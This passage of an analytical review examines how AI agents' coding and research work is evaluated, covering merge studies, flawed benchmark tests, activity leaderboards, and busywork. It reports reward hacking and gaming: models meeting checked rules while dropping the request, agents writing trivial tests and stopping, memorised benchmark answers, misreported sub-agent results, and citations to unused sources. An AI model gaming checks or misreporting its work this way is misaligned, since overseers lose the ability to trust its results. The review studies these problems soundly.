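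METR does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises the change after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the complaints about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about a year old by October 2026, and newer models may do better. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, but the difference is only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release.

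### What the passing changes lacked

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes an earlier and smaller comparison, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis). The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's work passed all the human-written tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points.

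METR staff then examined one run for each of 15 tasks and judged whether a maintainer could merge it as delivered. Four of the 15 had passed their tests, but none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other problems with code quality. One also had a faulty core function that the human-written tests had missed. The 11 changes that failed their tests had broadly similar rates of every problem except faulty core functions, so in this small sample, passing the tests was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work.

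One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji and other composite characters. The human programmer had written 26 tests for it, and the agent's version passed them all. It behaved like the human version but was longer, repeated checks it did not need, and did not use a function in the project that already counted such characters. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make the change ready to merge.

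METR estimated that the four passing changes would take an average of 26 minutes to finish, about a third of the time a person had taken to do a typical task from the start. A maintainer might therefore save time by finishing a change they would not merge as delivered, but the estimates are rough, and the people who made them were not the projects' maintainers. The tasks also came from a trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, so a nearly finished change does not necessarily save time. Both projects are mature and strict about documentation and style, and the same changes might have been good enough for a less demanding project.

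### Later evidence, and the limits of a merge

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's study of maintainers with models released in 2026. The closest follow-up is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers contributed to its 150 tasks, and each task took about 40 hours of work. Changes are graded by hidden tests and a maintainer-written rubric, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The rubric covers whether the change works, leaves other features intact, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions. Cognition reports that even the most capable models struggled with the benchmark at launch. We cannot tell from the results whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because Cognition has a commercial interest in them and the maintainers wrote criteria in advance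 instead of reviewing each change.

A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect measure of whether the work was good. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines coding agents' fixes meant to make programs run faster. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement and 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with a merged fix also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

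Some problems appear only after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) follows 6,774 merged agent changes and reports that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same projects. Little at the time of the merge distinguished the changes that would need a fix from the rest. A merge can also give an agent too much credit if a reviewer's comments or a person's edits made the change acceptable. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually inspects 717 agent pull requests and concludes that outcomes alone are not enough to judge an agent.

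METR's graders at least used tests that people had written for the job. Many agents write their own tests, and passing those is weaker evidence. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% had only weak explicit checks of the result, or none. The classification relies on the form of the code, so it may miss some tests that do verify something. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (Fu) reports, from experience training such agents, that they sometimes write a couple of easy tests and stop as soon as these pass. That account is anecdotal, but it is consistent with Banik's count.

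### Tests that reject correct work

METR mostly reviewed changes that had passed, so it was better able to find tests that were too lenient than tests that were too strict. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined the failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems (about 82), which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

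In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One problem asked the agent to make a diagram tool read type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds). The hidden tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the agent was not told to build. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs in a single change, but the benchmark described only one of them and tested for all three.

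OpenAI also found undeserved passes. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered nearly impossible to solve from the description. In one, its reasoning showed that it remembered, from a later version's release notes, an option that the hidden tests required. All the frontier models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so these must have been in their training data. OpenAI has an interest in explaining away its models' failures, but here it also reported a flaw that raised their scores. It no longer publishes results on the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels "Flawed".

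The audit complicates METR's result because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. When METR checked 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, it found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's figure is much higher partly because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and partly because it measured something else, since a test can be too strict even when the change that fails it is wrong. But METR did not choose its 31 changes at random. If the tests rejected more good work than METR assumed, the gap is smaller than 24 points. The comparison between 39% and 68% does not depend on METR's assumption because it includes only changes that passed.

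OpenAI first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 to be broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

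The tests in SWE-bench Pro also err in both directions. Many are too strict or enforce requirements that the prompt leaves out, but the engineers thought the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was that an incomplete fix could pass. The best pass rate had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. The overall score does not show how many passes and failures are undeserved, so an evaluator who finds that tests and people disagree should look at examples of both before blaming the agent.

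### Meeting the constraint and dropping the request

A check can also be completely accurate but cover only the least important part of a request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues studied this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), using IFBench, a benchmark that adds a rule to an ordinary request. For example, a user might ask for an explanation and require it to contain exactly five numbers. A program checks the rule but not the explanation. Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation service, relies on this check alone to rate how well models follow instructions.

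In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro, given only the request, wrote a full explanation that three LLM judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the rule about five numbers was added, its entire answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program gave this answer full marks, but the judges gave it 2. Among the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues compared, those that satisfied more rules tended to give worse answers. All of them answered well when there was no rule, so the poor answers were not because the models couldn't handle the requests.

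To find out whether training causes this, the researchers trained five small model configurations, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the checked rules. The average score for satisfying the rules rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while the quality of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality fell by 1.26 points even where the model had satisfied the rule before training. For example, one request was to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. A model that had given a decent explanation and obeyed the rule before training answered only "config" afterward.

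The quality ratings came from LLM judges, not people, and these judges may prefer longer answers, but length alone does not explain the ratings. In a separate test, Yoon and colleagues tried to protect quality by also rewarding a small model for answers to which its original version assigned a high probability, given the request alone. The model learned to exploit this reward too, by repeating itself. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

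Their proposed remedy, CALIF, places limits on this likelihood. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the rule and once without it. Write ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ for how likely it considers each of these answers, averaged over their tokens and given only the request. During training, a new answer with likelihood ℓ and rule score *v* earns:

- *v* if ℓ is below ℓ₀, because the answer may be neglecting the request
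- *v* + 0.1 if ℓ lies between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the answer satisfies at least one rule
- 0 if ℓ is above ℓ₁, because the answer may be repetitive

If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, the bonus does not apply. With this reward, the average rule score rose to 34.6 and quality stayed at 4.6. CALIF preserved answer quality but lost more than half of the improvement in the rule score. A simpler remedy, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, lost nearly all of it. On the smallest model, a penalty large enough to restore quality left the rule score at 23.0, compared with 22.2 before training.

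This is the clearest evidence so far of the shift that the multitask model predicts, because the researchers changed the reward and measured the part of the work that the reward did not cover. The rules are artificial, though, and the trained models are far smaller than current frontier models. A reward for passing tests also covers much more of a coding agent's job than a rule about five numbers does.

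### Sound engineering and a rejected paper

Research is harder to check automatically than code because part of the job is deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on such work using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agent could not look up the answers. They gave it each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs (processors for training and running models). Each paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

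The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose framework called OpenClaw, did the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the framework. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected it to get stuck on errors. But the researchers who wrote the original papers gave the agent's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that went far beyond the evidence, and writing that was hard to follow.

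The agent's early ideas were good, and the human authors said they resembled their own, but the agent dropped them after small, weak tests. In one run it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It then had AI reviewers assess its drafts, and they never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. They raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones, and the agent treated them as similarly important. It added caveats and narrowed its claims when it should have reconsidered the experiments. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

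Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no significant reward hacking. The agent abandoned its more marketable claims when the evidence did not support them, and it supplied code to reproduce every result. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each error. The finished papers were honest and reproducible but did not answer the questions.

These papers therefore differ from METR's passing changes. The code ran and the results could be reproduced, but the AI reviewers had already rejected the papers, and both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which any program could have checked. The agent's poor judgement and tendency to lose track of instructions explain these failures better than a pursuit of easily checked results. One collaborator complained that the hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as the agent discarded each one, which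 shows that an agent can drift towards small, defensible work even when no score rewards it.

Two papers are very little evidence. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they say so in the paper. The agent had to submit something, which may have encouraged it to write up a negative result. A repeat of one experiment, this time using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding framework, had similar problems, although the agent found a more realistic dataset. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

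### Assigned tasks and chosen ones

In all these experiments, a person chose the task. Somebody had reported each SWE-bench problem, and a maintainer had considered it worth fixing. When maintainers rejected an agent's change, they objected to how it solved the problem, not to the choice of problem. The results therefore show that passing a check can overstate the quality of assigned work, but they are only indirect evidence about what an agent would choose to do.

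An agent that chose its own tasks might narrow METR's gap without becoming more useful, for example by correcting only spelling mistakes in comments. Yoon and colleagues show that training can move a model's effort from one part of an answer to another, but they gave their models no choice of tasks. Kirgis and colleagues came closer by letting their agent choose its own experiments, but a person chose the question first.

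## How counting activity produces busywork

Unlike a test, which can fail, a count of activity goes up with every unit of work, whether or not anybody wanted it. Teams like these counts because software produces them automatically, and for some purposes they are the right figure. For example, a company has to know how many tokens it is paying for. Problems start when people treat the count as a measure of value and use it to rank, reward, instruct or train.

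### Why a count rewards carrying on

Suppose an agent's best proposal of the week saves its user 60 minutes, the second best saves 30, the third 20, and the *k*th 60/*k*. The user spends 5 minutes reviewing each one. Every proposal after the twelfth takes more time to review than it saves.

| Proposals made | Score by count | Time saved | Review time | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 186 minutes | 60 minutes | 126 minutes |
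| 50 | 50 | 270 minutes | 250 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 100 | 100 | 311 minutes | 500 minutes | −189 minutes |

Every proposal in this invented example is correct and saves some time, and the agent's first dozen are well worth having. But the hundredth adds as much to the score as the first, so an agent that maximises its weekly count has no reason to stop at twelve.

Splitting work also raises a count. If a reviewer needs five minutes to recall the background of each change, dividing one change into ten adds nine to the count and 45 minutes to the review. Splitting is still sometimes a good idea. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) quotes a maintainer who rejected an agent's pull request, writing "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". The count rises by the same amount whether the agent split the work to help the reviewer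 or to pad its total.

People who pad their own output bear some of the consequences. The work bores them and takes up their day, and the colleagues who have to review it eventually complain. Boredom doesn't slow an agent down, and somebody else reviews its work. The token bill limits the padding somewhat, but only whoever runs the agent pays it. When an agent submits changes to an open-source project, people who may never have asked for the work have to review them.

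Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review about this imbalance. They describe an implicit contract in which contributors make a change easy to review and reviewers give it their scarce attention. A generated change can have a polished description and its own tests and still leave the reviewer to work out why the project needs it and who will maintain it. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a reason specific to the project, evidence beyond automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility later. A count of changes measures none of these. Respondents did not reject changes merely because an AI had written them, but these are stated preferences, and a tired reviewer may be less discriminating than the survey suggests.

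### Token leaderboards at Amazon and Meta

People try to raise a count as soon as they think their manager is looking at it, and in 2026 some of them used AI agents to do it.

The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* relays a Financial Times report. Amazon had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and earlier in the year token consumption had begun to appear on internal leaderboards. Employees told the newspaper that some colleagues were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents that can sort email or trigger software releases, just to use more tokens. Officially, the figures played no part in performance reviews, but one employee said that managers looked at them and that some people had become very competitive.

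A developer can meet the weekly target by using an AI tool once a week and gains nothing by using it more. The leaderboard has no such ceiling, because whoever is in second place can always use more tokens. Tokens also cost money, yet someone who solves a problem with one short, well-chosen request ranks below someone who leaves an agent running all night without making progress.

According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We may be flying blind’*, Amazon shut down one such leaderboard, KiroRank, on 29 May. Employees had built it, according to the Financial Times, and Amazon told Lichtenberg that it was still in beta and that only some staff had used it. The company said that it tracks token use to understand cost and efficiency, and that it discourages people from using that figure to measure developers' productivity. Even if this is true, it may have made little difference to a developer who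 believed that the ranking mattered.

The Decoder says that Meta employees have done similar "tokenmaxxing", but does not describe what Meta counted or how it responded. The evidence on Amazon is also thin, because both articles rely on the Financial Times and its unnamed sources, and neither estimates how many employees inflated their figures or how much work they wasted.

In these cases employees told agents to run pointless tasks to raise the measure, so the leaderboards are evidence of how staff respond to incentives, but not of what an agent would choose to do by itself. The agents made padding easier. An employee who wanted to inflate a count of finished reports by hand would have had to write the reports, but an agent can do pointless work while its user does something else.

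### Agents that drifted into watching and filing

A few people who let agents choose their own tasks have published what the agents did. Each of the three accounts below describes a single case, and no outsider has checked the logs. Agents wrote two of the accounts.

The most detailed account is Commit's *3,000 Tasks, 6,773 Reflections, and the Same Mistake Six Times*, published on the blog of a company that was using an agent called PicoClaw to run its operations. Over 38 days in March and April 2026, the system accumulated 3,083 tasks, 92.2% of which it had created itself. Of all the tasks, 1,192 involved monitoring or checking, such as seeing whether a badge had appeared on another company's website, and 520 involved building or publishing something.

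The post describes this as spending 69% of its effort on watching, but that percentage is monitoring's share of the monitoring and building tasks alone. Monitoring made up 39% of all the tasks, building 17%, and the remaining 44% were neither. The figures also don't measure time, so a check that takes a minute counts as much as an essay that takes an afternoon. The imbalance in hours may have been much smaller than 2.3 to 1.

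According to the post, an agent judged by its success rate will drift towards checking because checking is safe, feels productive and never fails embarrassingly. In one episode that fits this explanation, the agent's success rate fell to 72% one week because several ambitious tasks ran into missing passwords and other outside obstacles. It then recovered to 94%, which the post attributes to the ambitious tasks running out and leaving routine monitoring. Anyone watching only the success rate would have thought the agent was improving.

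But the post does not report that anyone trained the agent on its success rate, and the way tasks were queued could explain some of the repetition. One task, publishing a blog post once a human had approved it, failed 44 times because the approval never came. Each failure created a follow-up task, which looked for the approval, failed to find it and created another. Another 170 tasks concerned the badge on the other company's site, which the agent could do nothing about. A queue that creates a new task for every unfinished one will fill with checks even if the agent has no preference for them. The company also had a view to promote, since its blog argues that records of behaviour are the only honest basis for trust.

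In Seeking Gradient's *How I Got My AI Agent to Stop Doing Busy Work*, the busywork seems to come more from the instructions. The operator had told an agent to build landing pages (the pages a customer sees after clicking an advertisement) for paying clients. The agent ran every hour with the instruction to "advance the landing page business". It spent its first days producing documents such as a template for a verification log and a checklist for a policy on claims. Because it had to make progress every hour, it could not choose to do nothing, and a new template was the easiest progress to make.

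The operator rewrote the agent's instructions to count built pages and deployed sites as real work, but not templates or checklists. The next day the agent closed 17 tasks, several of which produced finished pages that a reviewer rated highly. It also wrote eight documents to send three emails. The operator had changed the agent's schedule and its main coding tool in the same edit, so the new definition of work may explain only part of the improvement.

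*200 Cycles* covers an agent that ran for 33 days. The agent completed 78% of the goals it set itself but only 43% of those its user set, because it proposed goals that needed no passwords, accounts or response from outsiders. Commit's agent did worse on its self-directed tasks, failing 13.4% of them compared with 5.6% of those from its human operator. The two agents' results could easily differ because of what each operator asked for. Neither agent's completion rate measures whether the goals were worth pursuing.

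These reports can't show that a count caused the drift, because no operator ran the same agent with and without a count. The controlled experiment on agent loops in the next section is better evidence about cause.

### Why maintainers reject agents' pull requests

Open-source projects keep public records of what agents submit and what happens to it, so the samples are much larger. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers made without it. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent-assisted requests and 91.0% of the others. Among the merged requests that the researchers classified by hand, 18.8% of the agent-assisted ones involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the others. The agent-assisted ones also more often involved documentation (22.1% against 14.0%) and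 tidying existing code (24.9% against 14.9%).

That is roughly what we would expect if agents favoured small, checkable work. But these developers were directing the tool and may have given it the jobs they found tedious, which is a sensible use of an agent.

Ehsani and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and found that projects merged 71% of them. The rate was 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for changes meant to improve performance. Documentation had the highest rate of the three for every agent. If a developer rewarded an agent for each merged pull request, the agent could raise its score by writing more documentation and avoiding performance work.

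The researchers then looked for the reasons behind 600 rejections. In 38% of them, no person had meaningfully engaged with the pull request before it closed. Another 23% duplicated existing work, 17% failed automated checks, and in 4% a maintainer said that the project did not want the feature. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* sorted 353 rejections into different categories: clear technical failures (35.7%), workflow reasons, such as replacement by a newer change or a submission made only as a trial (31.2%), and no visible reason (33.1%).

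*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) and *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) also report how often maintainers close agents' pull requests without explanation.

| Study | Rejections examined | Share without an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* | Several agents | 67.9% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92, Claude Code | 64.1% |
| *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* | Security changes, several agents | 38.8% |
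| Ehsani and colleagues | 600, five agents | 38% (no meaningful human review) |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 353, five agents | 33.1% |

The figures differ partly because they are based on different definitions. The two highest include every rejection without clear feedback from a reviewer, while the lowest excludes rejections with a failed automated check, even if nobody commented on the failure.

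Of the 92 rejected pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues examined, 59 had no stated reason, so it is unclear how much of the rejected work was busywork. Maintainers rejected one for adding no value. It was technically correct but did not address the bottlenecks slowing the program down. If the stated reasons are accurate, the share rejected for adding no value could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the unexplained rejections had that cause, to 65%, if all of them did.

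Agents sometimes abandon a submission after a person has spent time on it. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, call the burden on maintainers an "attention tax". They counted a pull request as abandoned if a person had commented on it, the agent made no further change for more than two weeks, and the project rejected it. Among 2,364 pull requests with human feedback, the rate was 3.8%, ranging from 0.9% for Devin to 10.0% for OpenAI's Codex. By this strict definition the problem is real but small, which fits poorly with their claim that agents "frequently fail" at revising their work. They also found that 28.3% of all the agents' pull requests merged within a minute, which left little time to read the code after it was submitted, though somebody may have read it before.

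Dao and colleagues, Ehsani and colleagues, and *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* all use the same dataset, AIDev, which became public in July 2025. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across three independent samples, and the agents they studied are more than a year old.

### Contributions that maintainers called slop

Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for AI-generated contributions that they consider low in quality or value. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests whose titles or labels contained words such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to a peak of 342 in May 2026. Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 and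 closed nearly all the rest, typically within about six hours.

The researchers read the discussions and noted every reason that maintainers gave. They placed five pull requests in the category "low hanging fruits", which covers minor changes without added value, such as fixing typos or rephrasing documentation. A related category, "pointless change", contains 92, including reformatted code and repairs to parts of a program that the project was already phasing out. Together the two categories make up at most 5.5% of the sample. Maintainers more often cited a breach of the project's AI policy (141) or changes that made no sense to them (122).

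The largest category, "unspecified", contains 439 pull requests. That is about a quarter of the total, although Raskin and colleagues write at one point that a majority had no explanation. Two projects, huggingface/transformers and pallets/click, supplied 339 of the 439 unexplained cases and 42% of the whole sample. Maintainers of the other projects usually gave a reason, and they seldom said that the change was trivial.

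These pull requests may underrepresent trivial work, though, because a maintainer can merge a harmless correction to a comment in seconds without labeling it. The search also misses projects that use other words or simply close unwanted changes. The label reflects a maintainer's impression, so it can be applied to a beginner's clumsy work, and it doesn't show whether an agent or a person picked the task. Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests linked to an issue in the project's records, so many of them at least addressed something that someone had written down.

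Filtering pull requests automatically by size would not help much, because the median flagged pull request changed two files, the same as in a 2014 study of ordinary pull requests, long before coding agents. GitHub has begun to let maintainers limit how many pull requests one user can have open, which reduces the reward for volume without requiring anyone to judge quality. Such defences can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been.

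### Output compared with outcomes

A rising count isn't necessarily bad news. If an agent makes three times as many changes and each is worth as much as before, the project gets three times the value. Dismissing every increase as busywork would mean missing real progress, so it is more useful to compare output with the results it leads to.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) makes one such comparison inside a company under what its subtitle calls a "2x mandate". As AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, the total rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The share that merged stayed almost flat, so the additional work did not pile up unfinished. Per developer, pull requests that undo an earlier change rose to 1.4 times the baseline, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so reversals fell by about a fifth relative to output.

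This is good evidence that the extra code was not mostly broken, but weaker evidence that anybody needed it, because developers undo changes that cause trouble and have little reason to undo ones that are merely unnecessary. The flat merge rate also means less because people were making fewer of the decisions. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each roughly doubled, yet the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. The company coped by letting more work skip human review.

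Among pull requests that people reviewed, AI-written ones also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, for the same author, month and size of change. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, but suggests that the agents' changes may have been narrower. If so, the faster average partly reflects which jobs agents get, and the comparison within one author's work is fairer.

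A second comparison follows the work through to released software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, including records of when they used AI tools, to compare those who adopted a tool with similar developers. It measured activity by commits, which are saved sets of changes to code. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous ones. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

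Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between 180% and 30% to the parts of the job that people still do, such as deciding what to build and approving it for release. The gap therefore doesn't measure the share of busywork, since most of the additional commits would still be waiting for a person even if all of them were competent and wanted. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does very little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that releases depend equally on work that AI speeds up and work that only people do. With that elasticity, multiplying the AI's part by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and no increase in the AI's part alone could raise it by more than 26%.

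Whatever the reason for the gap, scoring agents by commits would have overstated the growth in released software sixfold. Releases still grew by 30%, a substantial gain that critics of activity measures have to accept.

It is less certain that the additional releases helped anyone. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. Total usage is hard to increase, though, because people have only so many hours in a day, and a better app can replace a worse one without changing the total. Software that a company writes for its own staff also never appears in these marketplaces.

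## Grounding proposals and their results in evidence

Software can count what an agent produces, but finding out what the work achieved takes separate evidence. The first account of the results usually comes from the agent itself, so a proposal needs evidence independent of that account. Before anyone acts, independent evidence should support the claim that a problem exists, and afterwards it should show that the action helped.

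Suppose an agent correctly reports that most visitors to a company's signup page leave without signing up. It cites the site's analytics and three genuine messages from people who weren't sure they could trust the company. The agent proposes adding a customer's testimonial, the company agrees, and signups fall because the longer page discourages visitors. The agent had good evidence of a problem but none that a testimonial would solve it. This example is invented, but in an experiment described below, an agent did add a testimonial to a signup page, and simulated signups fell from 97 to 91.

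The reverse can also happen. An agent might restart a server because it misread a log, and by chance clear a fault nobody had noticed. An evaluator who gives one score for "evidence" cannot tell these cases apart.

### Scoring the evidence for a problem

Bui and Evangelopoulos propose a measure of the first kind of grounding, called the Context Grounding Score. For every message that the agent shows, annotators list the facts that it needs as support, using only what the agent could have known at the time. The score is

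CGS = (1/*n*) Σ *F*₁(*G*, *G*\*) × faithful(*m*, *G*)

*n* is the number of messages shown, *G* is the set of facts the agent cited for message *m*, and *G*\* is the annotators' set. *F*₁ measures the overlap between the two sets as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited facts that the message needed) and recall (the share of needed facts that the agent cited). The last term is 1 if the cited facts support every factual claim in the message, and 0 otherwise.

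Take the earlier example of the payment provider that is about to retire an old version of its API. A warning to the team needs five facts: the release note, the code that calls the old version, the ticket, the test warnings and the chat thread about migrating. Suppose the agent shows three messages that week:

| Message | Facts cited | Needed facts cited | *F*₁ | Faithful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
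| The old version will stop working in two weeks | 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.67 | Yes | 0.67 |
| A link in the documentation is broken | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| The checkout page will fail tomorrow | 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 | No | 0 |

The agent's score is the average, 0.56. The third message cites all the right evidence but scores zero because the evidence gives a different date. The formula also discourages an agent from citing too many facts. If it cited 50, including all five that mattered, its precision would be 0.1 and its *F*₁ only 0.18.

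But the formula gives every fact equal weight. Suppose the chat thread shows that the team finished migrating yesterday. An agent that cites the other four facts and misses this one still scores 0.89 for a pointless warning. The faithfulness test also compares the message only with the facts the agent cited, so a message that repeats an error in the release note passes.

The average covers only messages that the agent showed. If the agent had not shown the third message, its score would have been 0.83, and it would have scored 1 by reporting only the broken link. Bui and Evangelopoulos therefore want evaluators to report this score next to one for whether the agent chose the right action at the right moment, without merging the two. They report no results for the measure. Nobody has shown how well annotators would agree on which facts a message needs, and Bui and Evangelopoulos allow for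 several acceptable sets of evidence because developers will differ.

An evaluator who uses the score also has to check that the sources are real. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to pages that do not exist from citations to real pages that do not support the claim. A program can find most of the nonexistent pages by trying to open the links, but somebody has to read a real page to check that it supports the claim. In a 2025 benchmark that the paper quotes, the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, though both systems are now old.

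### Sources that an agent cites but does not use

A citation can be real and support the claim even though the agent never relied on it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied this in research agents, which answer questions by searching several sources. Developers often train these agents with a reward for correct answers and properly formatted searches. An agent can earn that reward by running a search, ignoring the results and answering from memory, which Ma and colleagues call *tool-call hacking*. Their definition suggests testing for it by changing the search results in a way that ought to matter and checking whether the agent's reasoning or answer changes.

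In the most extreme version, Ma and colleagues replaced everything a search returned with the single word "content". An agent called DeepResearcher carried on as though it had found what it was looking for and planned its next step. The agent they trained with their own method wrote that it had found nothing relevant and would try another tool. They print only one short example but say they saw the same behaviour consistently.

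They also retrained DeepResearcher with more tools, and it then made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages. This is weaker evidence, because an agent that relies heavily on one tool may still read the results.

Their training method rewards the agent partly for relying on evidence. After each search, the agent has to say whether the results were useful and, if so, cite them by number. The trainer then replaces the cited text with off-topic text and measures how much the probability of a "useful" verdict changes. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the agent receives a reward of 0.6, and if it stays at 0.9, the agent receives nothing. The reward also depends on whether the citations are valid, whether the final answer is supported and, increasingly as training goes on, whether the answer is correct.

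On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, an LLM judge scored the resulting agent 67.2 out of 100 and DeepResearcher, with the same tools, 61.7. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar set, the scores were 78.0 and 67.4. Both agents used a small 7-billion-parameter model. The method tests whether the agent's verdict on its sources depends on those sources, but the agent's answer may still not depend on them.

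Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, provide a more independent check. They gave a model five passages and asked it who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of an old Batman TV episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still among the passages.

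This happened for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did it about as often. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points, so these rewards may have had a small effect but probably not a large one. The doctored passage contained part of the answer, so the test mainly shows how easily matching words attract a citation, and is only indirect evidence of where the original answer came from. The models were also small, and Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' own searching.

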